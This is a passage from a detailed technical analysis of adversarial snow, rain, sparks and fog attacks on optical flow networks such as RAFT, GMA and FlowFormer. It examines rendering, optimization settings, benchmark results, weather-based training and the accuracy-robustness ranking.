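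As written, the formula adds *m* after converting to the second camera's coordinates, so "down" means down in the camera's view. If the camera were tilted, snow would not fall toward the ground unless the program rotated *m* first.

The projected position usually lies between pixels, so Schmalfuss and colleagues use bilinear interpolation to divide the flake's brightness among neighboring pixels. A dot one pixel wide at horizontal position 100.3 puts 70% of its brightness into pixel 100 and 30% into pixel 101. Moving it right by 0.1 changes the split to 60% and 40%, so the optimizer can calculate how each movement affects the image. If the program rounded the position to the nearest pixel, a tiny movement would leave the image unchanged and the gradient would be zero.

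### A soft test for occlusion

An ordinary renderer hides a flake when a surface lies in front of it. This all-or-nothing rule has no useful gradient either, because visibility stays constant until it suddenly jumps. The differentiable version replaces the jump with a sigmoid curve:

$$V_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(d_t-D_t)}},\qquad t=1,2$$

where $d_t$ is the flake's depth, $D_t$ is the scene's depth at the pixel, and β controls how abrupt the transition is. Schmalfuss and colleagues use 250 for plain rendering and 30 for computing gradients. For a wall at a depth of 5, the two settings give:

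| Flake's depth | Visibility, β = 250 | Visibility, β = 30 | Slope, β = 250 | Slope, β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.90 (in front) | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 4.98 | 0.993 | 0.646 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 5.00 (level with the wall) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| 5.02 | 0.007 | 0.354 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 5.10 (behind) | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The slope is the visibility lost per unit of depth. At a depth of 5.10, the sharp setting correctly hides the flake, but its slope is practically zero, so it gives the optimizer no indication that moving the flake forward would reveal it. The soft setting has a large enough slope to indicate this, but it shows 5% of a flake that should be invisible, and 35% at 5.02, just behind the wall.

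Both values of β depend on the dataset's unit of depth. If a tester converts depths from meters to centimeters, every difference becomes 100 times as large, and β has to be divided by 100 to give the same transition.

The soft test is off by default in the code, and Schmalfuss and colleagues turn it on only for fog in their published attack commands. For the other effects, the optimizer apparently accounts for how a particle's position changes the image, but not for how that position changes the particle's visibility. Fog may need the soft test more because a cloud can be 451 pixels wide and overlap objects at many depths.

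### Blending flakes into the image

After multiplying each template by its visibility, the program adds the particles to every color channel *c* in one of two ways:

$$\text{additive:}\quad I_c\leftarrow I_c+\sum_j\gamma_c^j\theta^jB^j$$

$$\text{alpha:}\quad I_c\leftarrow I_c\Big(1-\sum_j\theta^jB^j\Big)+\sum_j\gamma_c^j\theta^jB^j$$

Here γ is the particle's color and *B* is its template. If a white flake with θ*B* = 0.5 is in front of a wall with a brightness of 0.3, additive blending gives 0.8 and alpha blending gives 0.65. In front of a sky at 0.8, additive blending gives 1.3, which an ordinary image can only store as 1, while alpha blending gives 0.9. Additive particles can only brighten the image, as lights do, while alpha-blended particles look more solid.

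Both formulas consist of sums and products, so they are already differentiable. Conventional alpha blending requires sorting particles by depth and drawing them from back to front. Schmalfuss and colleagues avoid this with Meshkin's method, which handles all particles in parallel but is an approximation that becomes inaccurate where opaque particles overlap. For two overlapping flakes, each with opacity 0.6, it gives the background a weight of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, whereas sorted blending gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

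Schmalfuss, Mehl, Bruhn and colleagues reworked the snow and rain renderer for *RobustSpring*. They switched from additive to order-independent alpha blending, accounted for the scene's overall illumination, and extended the particle paths to stereo cameras and more than two time steps. Their fog fades each pixel toward a uniform gray according to its depth, without using particles. This leaves an attacker little to adjust except the fog's density and brightness. In *Distracting Downpour*, an optimizer can also change the positions of the clouds.

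An attacker can also use a renderer that has no gradients. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models that optimizes raindrops and lighting with CMA-ES, which tries random candidates and shifts its sampling toward the better ones. CMA-ES suits problems with few parameters, but the snow attack can adjust ten numbers per flake (three for each of two offsets, three for color and one for opacity), or 30,000 for 3,000 flakes. Standard CMA-ES would then need a covariance matrix with 900 million entries.

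### What the optimizer can change

The attack optimizes the two offsets, the colors and the opacities, while keeping the initial positions, the common motion and the templates fixed. The first offset, $\delta_{p_1}$, moves a flake in both frames without changing its 3D motion. The second, $\delta_{p_2}$, moves it only in the second frame, so it falls slightly faster, slower or at a different angle. The model does not require neighboring flakes to deviate in the same direction, as they would in a gust of wind.

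Colors and opacities must stay between 0 and 1. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore optimize an unrestricted variable η = atanh(2ξ − 1), where ξ is the color or opacity. PCFA uses the same change of variables, which has the drawback that pure white corresponds to infinity.

The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{AEE}(\check f,f^t)+\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{\alpha_k}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal P}\frac{\|\delta_{p_k}^j\|_2^2}{d_k^j}$$

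where $\mathcal P$ is the set of particles. The first term draws the prediction toward the target, which is zero flow in all the published weather attacks. The second discourages large offsets, with both weights $\alpha_k$ set to 1,000. Colors and opacities carry no penalty.

Dividing the squared 3D offset by depth lets distant flakes move farther, since the same 3D movement covers fewer pixels in the background. Schmalfuss and colleagues say this encourages similar movements in the image, but it compensates only partly. A flake at a depth of 8 needs four times the 3D offset of a flake at a depth of 2 to move equally far on screen. Squaring the offset makes its penalty 16 times as large, and dividing by depth reduces this to 4 times. Dividing by the square of the depth would penalize equal image movements equally.

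### Working settings

The supplement and the code together give these settings for the four main effects:

| | Snow | Rain | Sparks | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Largest template, pixels | 71 | 51 | 41 | 451 |
| Motion between frames, scene units | 0.2 down | 0.2 down | 0.05 up | None |
| Random variation of motion | None | 10% in length, 4° in angle | 20% in length, 60° in angle | None |
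| Motion blur, share of motion | None | 15% | 30% | None |
| Color | White | White | Red | White |
| Optimized | Both offsets, color, opacity | Both offsets, color, opacity | Both offsets, color, opacity | First offset, color, opacity |

Each attack runs for 750 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.00001. In 2022, the team tried between 1,000 and 5,000 snowflakes and settled on 3,000 as a compromise between attack strength and visual density. The fog attack keeps its second offset at zero so that the clouds stay still in the scene.

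Anyone reproducing the attacks will find some inconsistencies. The supplement by Schmalfuss and colleagues lists alpha blending for fog, but the commands in the code use additive blending. Sparks are also a brighter red in the code. The supplement's columns for random angle and random length appear to be swapped, since it gives rain an angle of 0.1 and a length variation of 4. In their replication data, the rain files are named "rain_1500" after the blur length of 0.15, not the number of drops.

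### Geometry and computing time

The renderer needs depth maps, camera poses and the camera's projection matrix. The public data for Spring's test frames include neither depth nor poses, so the *RobustSpring* team estimated both. They computed poses with COLMAP, a program that reconstructs camera positions from images, and depth from disparities predicted by the network MS-RAFT+, whose average error on Spring validation frames was 1.09 pixels. At a true disparity of 20 pixels, that error changes the estimated depth by about 5%, or a quarter of a unit for a wall at a depth of 5. Flakes that pass close to the wall could then appear on the wrong side of it. The team checked the poses only by looking at the rendered weather, which they found realistic.

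Every optimization step renders the particles, runs the network and computes gradients through both. At 750 steps per frame pair, the 1,041 pairs in Sintel's training set take about 781,000 steps. Schmalfuss and colleagues ran most of their attacks on only the first five pairs from each scene, 115 in total, which takes about 86,000 steps. They report that optimizing snow for Sintel's test set can take several days on an Nvidia A100 graphics card, which they consider acceptable for an offline benchmark.

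A tester who only wants random weather can avoid this work because the replication data include rendered frames for Sintel, and measuring a network's response to them takes only forward passes. The data also include the particle files for the four main effects, so a tester can start an attack without sampling new flakes. The tester still has to compute the adversarial flakes for each network.

### What replaces the norm bound

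A weather attack has no single bound like PCFA's ε. The particle count, templates and common motion determine how far the frames depart from the originals. During optimization, the loss penalizes moving the flakes far from their random starting positions, but it sets no hard limit.

The learning rate probably limits the attack more than the penalty does. Adam rescales its gradients so that a variable rarely moves by much more than the learning rate in one step. Over 750 steps, a coordinate can therefore change by about 0.0075 scene units, unless the code scales the variables differently. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this moves a flake at a depth of 2 by less than 4 pixels and a flake at a depth of 10 by less than 1 pixel.

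By comparison, the penalty is weak. If all flakes were at a depth of 2 and used this whole allowance in every coordinate of both offsets, the penalty would add only 0.17 to the loss, whereas optimizing the snow in the 2022 experiments brought the flow more than 7 pixels closer to zero. An attacker with a higher learning rate or more steps could therefore probably move the flakes farther and do more damage.

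The same arithmetic suggests that the main attacks hardly change the particles' appearance. If η moves by 0.0075, a color changes by at most 0.004, or about one level out of 255, and white flakes change even less. Schmalfuss and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times as high when they optimized only the color and opacity of gray particles. At that rate, a particle could go from gray level 127 to about 208. Results from the two settings therefore support different conclusions about how much color matters.

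These limits apply to the small difference between random and adversarial weather. The difference between clean frames and random weather is much larger, and the robustness score includes both differences.

*RobustSpring* measures the larger difference with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and texture and equals 1 for identical images. It adjusts its snow, rain and fog until each has an SSIM of 0.70 with the original frames. Reporting the SSIM of adversarial weather against both the clean frames and the random weather would make attacks with different settings easier to compare, though it would not show whether either image looks real.

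### Does it look like ordinary weather?

In 2022, Schmalfuss and colleagues called their adversarial snow "indistinguishable from random snow to a human observer", and in 2023 they made the same claim for the other weather effects. They supported both claims with example images in which the flakes' positions hardly differ before and after optimization, but neither work reports a test with human observers.

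The claim is plausible, given how little the optimizer can move each flake. A snowflake that falls 0.2 units and drifts sideways by 0.0075 deviates from its original path by about 2 degrees. The random variation in the angle of rain is larger than that. Software might still detect the deviation in snow, because all the random flakes fall in parallel, but a person watching two frames probably wouldn't notice it.

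Adversarial snow can resemble randomly rendered snow and still look unlike real snow. In *Distracting Downpour*, rain falls at the same speed as snow, although real raindrops fall several times faster than snowflakes. The renderer only adds particles, so the ground stays dry and sunny scenes stay sunny. Schmalfuss and colleagues acknowledge that snow or rain in bright sunshine, as in their altered KITTI frames, is uncommon. *WeatherEdit* (2025), which is not an adversarial attack, describes a more complete approach. A generative model first changes the scene's overall look, which adding particles alone does not do, and a separate 3D model then adds moving particles.

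*RobustSpring* includes a perceptual study of its corruption strengths. Participants saw a clean frame next to versions with weak, medium and strong corruption, and picked the one that looked reasonably corrupted. In 14 sessions of ten comparisons each, they chose the strength used in the benchmark 87% of the time on average. The study covered fog but not snow, rain or optimized weather.

An easy, direct test would be to show observers the two frames of a pair in alternation, once with random snow and once with adversarial snow, and have them guess which snow was adversarial. If they were right about half the time over many pairs, that would support the claim that the two look alike. Testing whether the weather looks real would require showing the rendered frames next to footage of actual snowfall.

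## What weather attacks reveal beyond random weather

A network's score under adversarial snow measures how far its flow moves from the clean prediction. Any 3,000 snowflakes would cause some of that movement, wherever they fell. To isolate the optimizer's contribution, a tester also needs the score on the same frames for random snow with the same number, size and speed of flakes.

In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss and colleagues tested six networks against random and adversarial weather: FlowNet2, SpyNet, RAFT, GMA, FlowFormer and FlowNetCRobust. FlowNetCRobust is the version of FlowNetC that Schrodi, Saikia and Brox redesigned to withstand patch attacks. Except where noted, the figures below are robustness scores in pixels, where lower is more robust.

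### Random particles on Sintel

| Random particles | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flakes | 3.94 | 5.28 | 3.55 | 1.39 | 1.16 | 0.83 |
| 3,000 flakes (the standard snow) | 11.95 | 10.29 | 6.75 | 5.03 | 4.14 | 3.27 |
| 5,000 flakes | 23.42 | 14.62 | 8.67 | 9.81 | 7.91 | 5.53 |
| Short streaks, 3.75% of the motion | 15.60 | 12.95 | 6.44 | 4.04 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
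| Long streaks, 15% (the standard rain) | 10.86 | 11.52 | 4.64 | 3.50 | 2.49 | 2.05 |
| White sparks, additive blending | 14.05 | 14.68 | 6.47 | 5.49 | 4.63 | 4.68 |
| White sparks, alpha blending | 10.03 | 10.70 | 4.95 | 3.88 | 3.74 | 2.93 |
| Red sparks, additive (the standard sparks) | 12.57 | 12.07 | 4.21 | 3.74 | 2.95 | 3.03 |
| Small dust | 5.48 | 5.52 | 4.41 | 4.58 | 4.41 | 4.47 |
| Large, faint clouds | 2.23 | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 0.92 |
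| Large, denser clouds (the standard fog) | 4.72 | 5.25 | 5.87 | 3.59 | 3.66 | 3.24 |

The number of particles matters most. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 flakes multiplies RAFT's score by 7.1 and GMA's by 6.8, but SpyNet's by only 2.4. Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that accurate networks tolerate random particles better. This is true at 3,000 flakes, but in the densest snow RAFT does worse than SpyNet.

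Some of this movement is correct, because RAFT and FlowFormer detect the motion of individual particles, which appear as small circles in their flow fields. The score counts a correctly tracked snowflake as a deviation from the clean prediction, so a network could score zero only by ignoring the snow altogether.

Motion blur generally lowers the scores of SpyNet, RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer, but FlowNet2's score rises from 11.95 for unblurred flakes to 15.60 for short streaks, then falls for longer ones. The settings in Schmalfuss and colleagues' supplement show that more than blur changed. As the streaks get longer, the largest particle template shrinks from 71 to 51 pixels. The streaked particles also vary in speed and direction, while the unblurred flakes don't.

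In the color tests, white sparks disturb every network more than red, green or blue ones, probably because white sparks change all three color channels strongly. Switching the white sparks from additive to alpha blending lowers the scores by 19% for GMA and up to 37% for FlowFormer.

The size tests are the hardest to interpret because the "small" setting has 3,000 particles and the "large" one only 60, at a tenth of the opacity scale. RAFT's drop from 4.58 to 1.17 could therefore come from fewer or fainter particles as easily as from larger ones. Opacity alone can make a big difference, since RAFT's score is three times as high with the standard fog, which also has 60 clouds of the same maximum size but makes them more opaque. Small dust, which doesn't fall, disturbs all six networks about equally, so the advantage of the accurate networks doesn't extend to every kind of particle.

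### The same weather on KITTI

Schmalfuss and colleagues repeated the four standard effects on real driving frames from KITTI's training set:

| Random weather on KITTI | Snow | Rain | Sparks | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 8.32 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 7.30 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 7.71 | 4.99 | 4.28 | 7.20 |
| SpyNet | 5.49 | 3.59 | 3.15 | 11.48 |
| RAFT | 3.08 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 2.98 |
| GMA | 3.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 3.25 |
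| FlowFormer | 4.21 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 4.83 |

They conclude that results on Sintel generally carry over to real scenes. RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer again score lower than the three older designs under every effect, but the order among these three more accurate networks changes. FlowFormer has the lowest score for snow, rain and fog on Sintel, whereas on KITTI it scores higher than both RAFT and GMA for all four effects.

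The relative strength of the weather effects also differs between Sintel and KITTI. For FlowNet2, rain is almost as disruptive as snow on Sintel but less than half as disruptive on KITTI. Fog's effect on SpyNet nearly doubles from Sintel to KITTI. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that fog hides more in KITTI because its scenes are deeper and have fewer foreground objects. However, fog affects RAFT and GMA slightly less on KITTI than on Sintel.

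This check covers only random weather, rendered onto real frames. There are no corresponding results for adversarial weather on KITTI.

### How much optimization adds

The best-controlled comparison uses 3,000 gray particles that fall without motion blur. Schmalfuss and colleagues scored them on 115 Sintel pairs, first at their random starting values and then after optimizing their positions, colors and opacities:

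| Gray particles, 115 pairs | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.23 | 10.68 | 4.42 | 3.80 | 3.77 | 2.56 |
| Fully optimized | 14.23 | 16.01 | 7.78 | 8.32 | 9.50 | 5.71 |
| Increase, pixels | 4.00 | 5.33 | 3.36 | 4.52 | 5.73 | 3.15 |
| Ratio | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The three accurate networks start with lower scores, and optimization more than doubles them. The increases in pixels vary much less across networks than the ratios do, and they don't separate accurate networks from inaccurate ones. FlowFormer has the smallest increase and GMA the largest.

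White snow gives nearly the same result on the full Sintel training set. FlowNet2's score rises from 11.95 with random snow to 16.83 with adversarial snow (1.4 times), RAFT's from 5.03 to 10.32 (2.1 times) and GMA's from 4.14 to 9.85 (2.4 times). The gain from optimization is therefore not limited to gray particles or to the 115 pairs.

By the triangle inequality, subtracting the random score from the adversarial one gives only a lower limit on how far optimization moved the flow. For RAFT and gray particles, this limit is 4.52 pixels. The actual movement could be much larger, because random and adversarial particles may push the flow in different directions. Suppose a clean vector is (10, 0). Random snow changes it to (22, 0), for a score of 12, and adversarial snow changes it to (0, 0), for a score of 10. Optimization has moved the vector by 22 pixels, even though the score fell by 2.

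Something like this seems to happen with FlowNet2. In their 2022 snow experiments, Schmalfuss and colleagues reported the average distance from zero flow, which is simply the average length of the predicted vectors:

| Distance from zero flow | SpyNet | FlowNet2 | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random snow | 13.29 | 21.93 | 12.25 |
| Snow optimized on the tested network | 4.54 | 3.19 | 4.42 |
| Snow optimized on SpyNet | 4.54 | 16.54 | 10.33 |
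| Snow optimized on FlowNet2 | 13.80 | 3.19 | 10.67 |
| Snow optimized on GMA | 13.44 | 14.21 | 4.42 |

All three networks saw the same scenes, but FlowNet2's vectors in random snow were much longer than the others', so the random flakes probably added a lot of false motion. Optimized snow removed most of the motion, true and false. It must have changed FlowNet2's flow by at least 18.7 pixels on average, compared with at least 7.8 for GMA. By this measure, the optimizer had its largest effect on FlowNet2, the network with the smallest ratio in the gray-particle test. Although accurate networks lose proportionally more in the robustness scores, the optimizer does not necessarily have more control over them.

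A tester can avoid this ambiguity by saving the flow fields from both runs and computing the AEE between them directly.

The last three rows of the table show how specific the optimized snow is to one network. Compared with random snow, snow optimized on GMA shortens GMA's flow by 7.8 pixels, while snow optimized on SpyNet or FlowNet2 shortens it by less than 2. Snow optimized on the other networks doesn't affect SpyNet. Schmalfuss and colleagues describe the transferred snow as harmful to FlowNet2 and GMA. This is doubtful for FlowNet2, because its flow vectors were already too long and shortening them might bring them closer to the truth.

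The tests lack a useful baseline, which is the most damaging of 750 independent random snowfalls for each frame pair. The random scores come from a single draw of the particles, with a random seed of 0, while each attack renders 750 versions of the weather as it optimizes. With thousands of small flakes, the random draws would probably have similar effects and the attack would easily do more damage, but the comparison would show how much of the attack's extra damage comes from gradients and how much from having many attempts.

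### Positions, colors and step sizes

Schmalfuss and colleagues also optimized the properties of the gray particles separately:

| What the attack optimizes | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offset (moves a particle in both frames) | 13.54 | 15.65 | 7.08 | 7.39 | 8.64 | 5.33 |
| Second offset (second frame only) | 11.99 | 14.21 | 5.64 | 5.83 | 6.69 | 4.04 |
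| Color | 12.86 | 15.95 | 7.52 | 6.00 | 7.58 | 4.74 |
| Opacity | 11.70 | 14.45 | 6.75 | 5.29 | 6.24 | 3.56 |
| Both offsets | 14.08 | 15.87 | 7.71 | 8.27 | 9.42 | 5.49 |
| Color and opacity | 14.06 | 16.71 | 8.94 | 7.39 | 8.99 | 5.84 |
| All four | 14.23 | 16.01 | 7.78 | 8.32 | 9.50 | 5.71 |

The first offset is the most effective single property for four of the networks; for FlowNetCRobust and SpyNet, color is slightly more effective. The first offset changes only where a particle falls, not its 3D motion. On RAFT, it alone accounts for 3.59 of the 4.47 pixels that both offsets add. Most of the damage therefore comes from where the flakes are placed, and less from unusual movement, although Schmalfuss and colleagues find it plausible that changes to the particles' motion should have the strongest influence on motion estimation.

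The paper also sorts the networks into two groups. RAFT and GMA are more sensitive to changes in position, while FlowNetCRobust, SpyNet and FlowFormer are more sensitive to changes in color and opacity. The paper suggests that this could matter in night scenes, where there is less color to rely on. The evidence for the grouping is weak. Attacks on position and attacks on color and opacity differ by 5% for GMA, 6% for FlowFormer and at most 16% for any network. The learning rate for color and opacity was also 100 times the rate for position. Because position and color have no common unit, the choice of rates partly determines which attack looks stronger. Large changes in position are also penalized, while large changes in color are not.

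The step sizes probably also explain why optimizing all four properties hardly improves on optimizing the two offsets alone. The combined attack used the low learning rate for every variable, which leaves colors and opacities almost unchanged. It scores at most 0.22 pixels higher than the offsets alone, and for three networks it scores lower than optimizing color and opacity without any movement. These scores don't strictly prove that the search failed, because the attack minimizes the distance to zero flow while the table reports the distance from the clean prediction. A natural next experiment is a combined attack with a separate learning rate for each kind of variable, which might produce higher scores for all six networks.

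In the 2022 experiments, optimizing opacity alone reduced the distance between GMA's flow and zero only slightly, from 12.25 to 11.98 pixels. In the later test, it raised GMA's robustness score from 3.77 to 6.24. The particles, the blending and the measure all changed between the two, so we can't tell from these results how much opacity matters.

### Adversarial snow, rain and sparks

For the standard effects, Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized all four properties on the 115 pairs:

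| Adversarial weather | Snow | Rain | Sparks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 21.37 | 21.95 | 22.76 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 18.23 | 19.85 | 19.54 |
| SpyNet | 9.99 | 8.37 | 8.25 |
| RAFT | 11.20 | 9.53 | 8.72 |
| GMA | 10.90 | 8.22 | 9.39 |
| FlowFormer | 7.22 | 5.82 | 6.41 |

Snow changes the predictions of SpyNet, RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer the most. The predictions of FlowNet2 and FlowNetCRobust change slightly more under rain and sparks than under snow. FlowFormer has the lowest score under all three effects.

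Random rain affected GMA much less than random snow, with scores of 2.49 and 4.14. After optimization, the scores rose to 8.22 for rain and 10.90 for snow. Ranking weather effects by their random scores would therefore understate how much rain streaks can affect this network.

The random rain and spark scores come from the whole Sintel training set, but the adversarial ones come from a subset of 115 frame pairs. Dividing the adversarial scores by the random ones would therefore mix the gain from optimization with the effect of changing frames. Adversarial snow was scored on both sets, so it shows how large that effect can be. FlowNet2's score is 27% higher on the 115 pairs than on the full set, RAFT's is 9% higher and SpyNet's is almost the same.

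### Why does adversarial fog score lower than random fog?

Optimization is supposed to make weather more harmful. With fog, the published scores go the other way for all six networks:

| Fog | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full training set | 4.72 | 5.25 | 5.87 | 3.59 | 3.66 | 3.24 |
| Adversarial, 115 pairs | 2.32 | 3.37 | 2.28 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

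Schmalfuss and colleagues write that optimization amplifies the changes in the flow, and they make no exception for fog. The paper, its supplement and its code instructions do not explain the gap.

The different frames could contribute to RAFT's result, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. The 115 pairs are the first five from each scene, and fog might matter less in them. To explain the whole result, fog would have to score 74% lower on these pairs than on the full set, whereas adversarial snow scored the same or higher on them. The snow scores don't rule out a smaller effect, because fog and snow need not be difficult in the same frames.

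Optimization itself is unlikely to have made the fog nearly harmless. An attack that starts from random fog can always leave the fog unchanged. In principle, an attack that targets zero flow could reduce the robustness score if the fog had lengthened the flow vectors and the attack shortened them back toward the clean prediction, but that would be a strange coincidence on six networks. The learning rate also allows only tiny changes to each cloud's position and brightness. Such changes are enough to make 3,000 sharp-edged flakes more harmful, but it is hard to see how they would make 60 soft clouds, up to 451 pixels wide, nearly harmless.

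Schmalfuss and colleagues' published commands use additive blending both to generate the fog and to attack with it, but the supplement describes alpha blending. If the random scores came from alpha-blended images and the attack used additive blending, the two tests used different fog. Suppose a white cloud contributes 0.3 to neighboring pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.4. Alpha blending changes them to 0.44 and 0.58, reducing their difference from 0.2 to 0.14. Additive blending changes them to 0.5 and 0.7, which preserves the difference. Since flow networks match visual detail, additive fog could well disturb them less, even though additive sparks disturb them more.

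A mistake in the opacity could also explain the adversarial fog scores, which resemble those for the large, faint clouds in the random tests (1.17 for RAFT, 1.16 for GMA and 0.92 for FlowFormer). But the published attack command specifies the denser fog, so this is only a guess based on similar numbers. The soft occlusion test is another possible explanation, because the commands switch it on only for the fog attack.

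A short experiment could settle most of this. On the 115 pairs, a tester can score the finished fog images from Schmalfuss and colleagues, then load the matching particle files into the attack and score its fog before the first optimization step. If the two scores differ, the rendering is responsible, and if both are already low, the choice of frames is.

Until someone runs this check, RAFT's score of 0.92 is poor evidence that it can withstand fog. Random fog moves its flow by 3.59 pixels on the full set, and worst-case fog must move it at least as much.

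### Training RAFT on random snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained RAFT with random snow in 0%, 50% or 100% of the training frames from Sintel's final pass. They started each run from the same pretrained checkpoint and followed RAFT's usual training procedure. The training and test snow used different random seeds, so RAFT couldn't simply memorize the flakes.

| Share of snowy frames | 0% | 50% | 100% |
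|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness score, random snow | 4.19 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Robustness score, random rain | 3.60 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| Robustness score, random sparks | 3.64 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| Robustness score, random fog | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.57 |
| Robustness score, adversarial snow | 9.93 | 3.76 | 3.48 |
| Robustness score, adversarial rain | 8.02 | 5.96 | 5.61 |
| Robustness score, adversarial sparks | 8.47 | 5.68 | 5.49 |
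| Robustness score, adversarial fog | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Error on Sintel test, clean pass | 1.642 | 1.589 | 1.551 |
| Error on Sintel test, final pass | 3.167 | 3.155 | 3.384 |
| Outliers on KITTI training frames | 5.65% | 5.54% | 5.69% |

Training with snow in half the frames lowers the score under adversarial snow by 62%. Each setting has only one reported training run, but this drop is too large to dismiss as chance. Under the same attack on the same pairs, the RAFT weights released by its developers score 11.20, and the version retrained without snow scores 9.93. Neither training set contained snow, so this 1.3-pixel difference gives a rough idea of the variation between checkpoints, compared with the 6.2-pixel improvement from training with snow.

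The protection from training on snowy frames carries over to rain and sparks but not to fog, and it is weaker against adversarial weather than against random weather. Training on 50% snowy frames reduces the effect of random rain by 54% but that of adversarial rain by only 26%. For snow, the reductions are 78% and 62%. An optimizer can still find snow that moves the retrained network's flow about four times as far as random snow does. Someone who tested only with random snow would see a score of 0.91 and could miss this weakness. The attack is most informative here because a network trained on random weather will naturally do well when tested on similar weather.

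The adversarial scores may also overstate the retrained networks' robustness, because they come from Sintel training pairs and RAFT had trained on those scenes with other snow. Adversarial snow might do more damage in new scenes. The random-snow scores come from Sintel's test frames, so the resistance to random snow does extend to unfamiliar scenes.

Schmalfuss and colleagues also say that snow in half the frames improves accuracy and generalization. The accuracy figures are much less convincing than the robustness figures. The error on Sintel's final pass falls by 0.012 pixels, or 0.4%, and the KITTI outlier rate falls by 0.11 percentage points. Differences this small could easily come from the random order of the training data, and there is no way to tell without repeated runs. With snow in every frame, the final-pass error is 0.217 pixels higher than without snow, an increase 18 times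 as large as the claimed improvement.

The clean pass offers better support, because the error falls by 3% when half the frames have snow and by 6% when all of them do, though this trend rests on only three runs. The KITTI result is weak evidence of generalization for another reason. Schmalfuss and colleagues describe the retraining as a joint Sintel and KITTI phase and measure the outliers on KITTI's training frames, so RAFT may have trained on the same frames used to test it.

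The results suggest that training RAFT with snow in 50% of frames made it much more robust to falling particles without any measurable loss of accuracy. This is useful because adversarial training often makes networks less accurate on unaltered frames and takes much longer. Repeating each setting three to five times with different training seeds would show whether the small accuracy gains and the loss with 100% snowy frames are real.

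## Comparing architectures on accuracy and robustness

Training RAFT on snowy frames made it more robust without measurably reducing its accuracy, but comparisons between architectures have been less encouraging. When Schmalfuss and colleagues introduced PCFA in 2022, they used it for the first joint ranking of flow networks by accuracy and robustness. They measured accuracy by the official KITTI and Sintel scores. To measure robustness, they attacked the test frames of both datasets with a zero-flow target and a bound of 0.005, optimizing separate patterns for each frame pair.

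The accuracy and robustness rankings were nearly opposite. RAFT and GMA were the most accurate of the five networks, and PCFA changed their flow the most. SpyNet was the least accurate, and its flow changed the least. FlowNet2 and PWC-Net were in between on both measures. Schmalfuss and colleagues took this as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in flow networks, an idea that comes from research on image classifiers.

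The idea is that training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its predictions, including faint ones that a small change in pixel values can reverse. In optical flow, such a pattern might be the weak texture on a plain wall. A network that matches this texture can estimate the wall's motion well, but an attacker can overwrite the texture by shifting the colors a level or two. A network that ignores the texture has to estimate the motion from the wall's edges, which is less accurate but harder to attack.

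The 2022 ranking can support at most the weak form of the hypothesis, that the accurate networks built so far happen to be fragile, and not the strong form, that greater accuracy necessarily reduces robustness. The ranking covers only five networks, two of which (RAFT and GMA) share most of their design.

### Accuracy and robustness came from different weights

None of the checkpoints that Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked had been fine-tuned on KITTI, according to their supplement. Developers usually fine-tune a network on KITTI before submitting it to the KITTI leaderboard. The accuracy and robustness figures in the KITTI ranking were therefore probably measured on different sets of weights.

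In the supplement to *On the Generalization of Optical Flow* (2025), Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss list errors that show how much this can matter. Flow networks usually train first on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D, two large synthetic datasets of moving objects. The next stage uses a mixture that includes Sintel and KITTI, and the last stage uses KITTI alone. The average endpoint errors after each stage, in pixels, were:

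| Last training stage | RAFT on KITTI | GMA on KITTI | FlowFormer on KITTI | RAFT on Sintel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingThings3D | 5.45 | 6.07 | 6.19 | 2.82 |
| Mixture with Sintel and KITTI | 1.53 | 1.58 | 3.04 | 1.19 |
| KITTI | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5.97 |

The errors in the last two rows are artificially low where the networks had already trained on the test frames. Even so, no single RAFT checkpoint has both the best KITTI error and the best Sintel error. GMA and FlowFormer overtake RAFT on KITTI only after the last stage. Anyone who combined their leaderboard accuracy with the robustness of an earlier checkpoint would wrongly conclude that the attacked networks were more accurate than RAFT on KITTI.

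This problem does not change the broad order of the 2022 ranking. Among RAFT, PWC-Net, FlowNet2 and SpyNet, RAFT is the most accurate and SpyNet the least, with or without fine-tuning. In the patch tests by Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, RAFT's clean error on KITTI was 5.86 pixels, far too large for a checkpoint fine-tuned on KITTI, yet it was less than half of PWC-Net's error and about a quarter of SpyNet's. FlowNet2's error after training on FlyingThings3D was 10.64 pixels.

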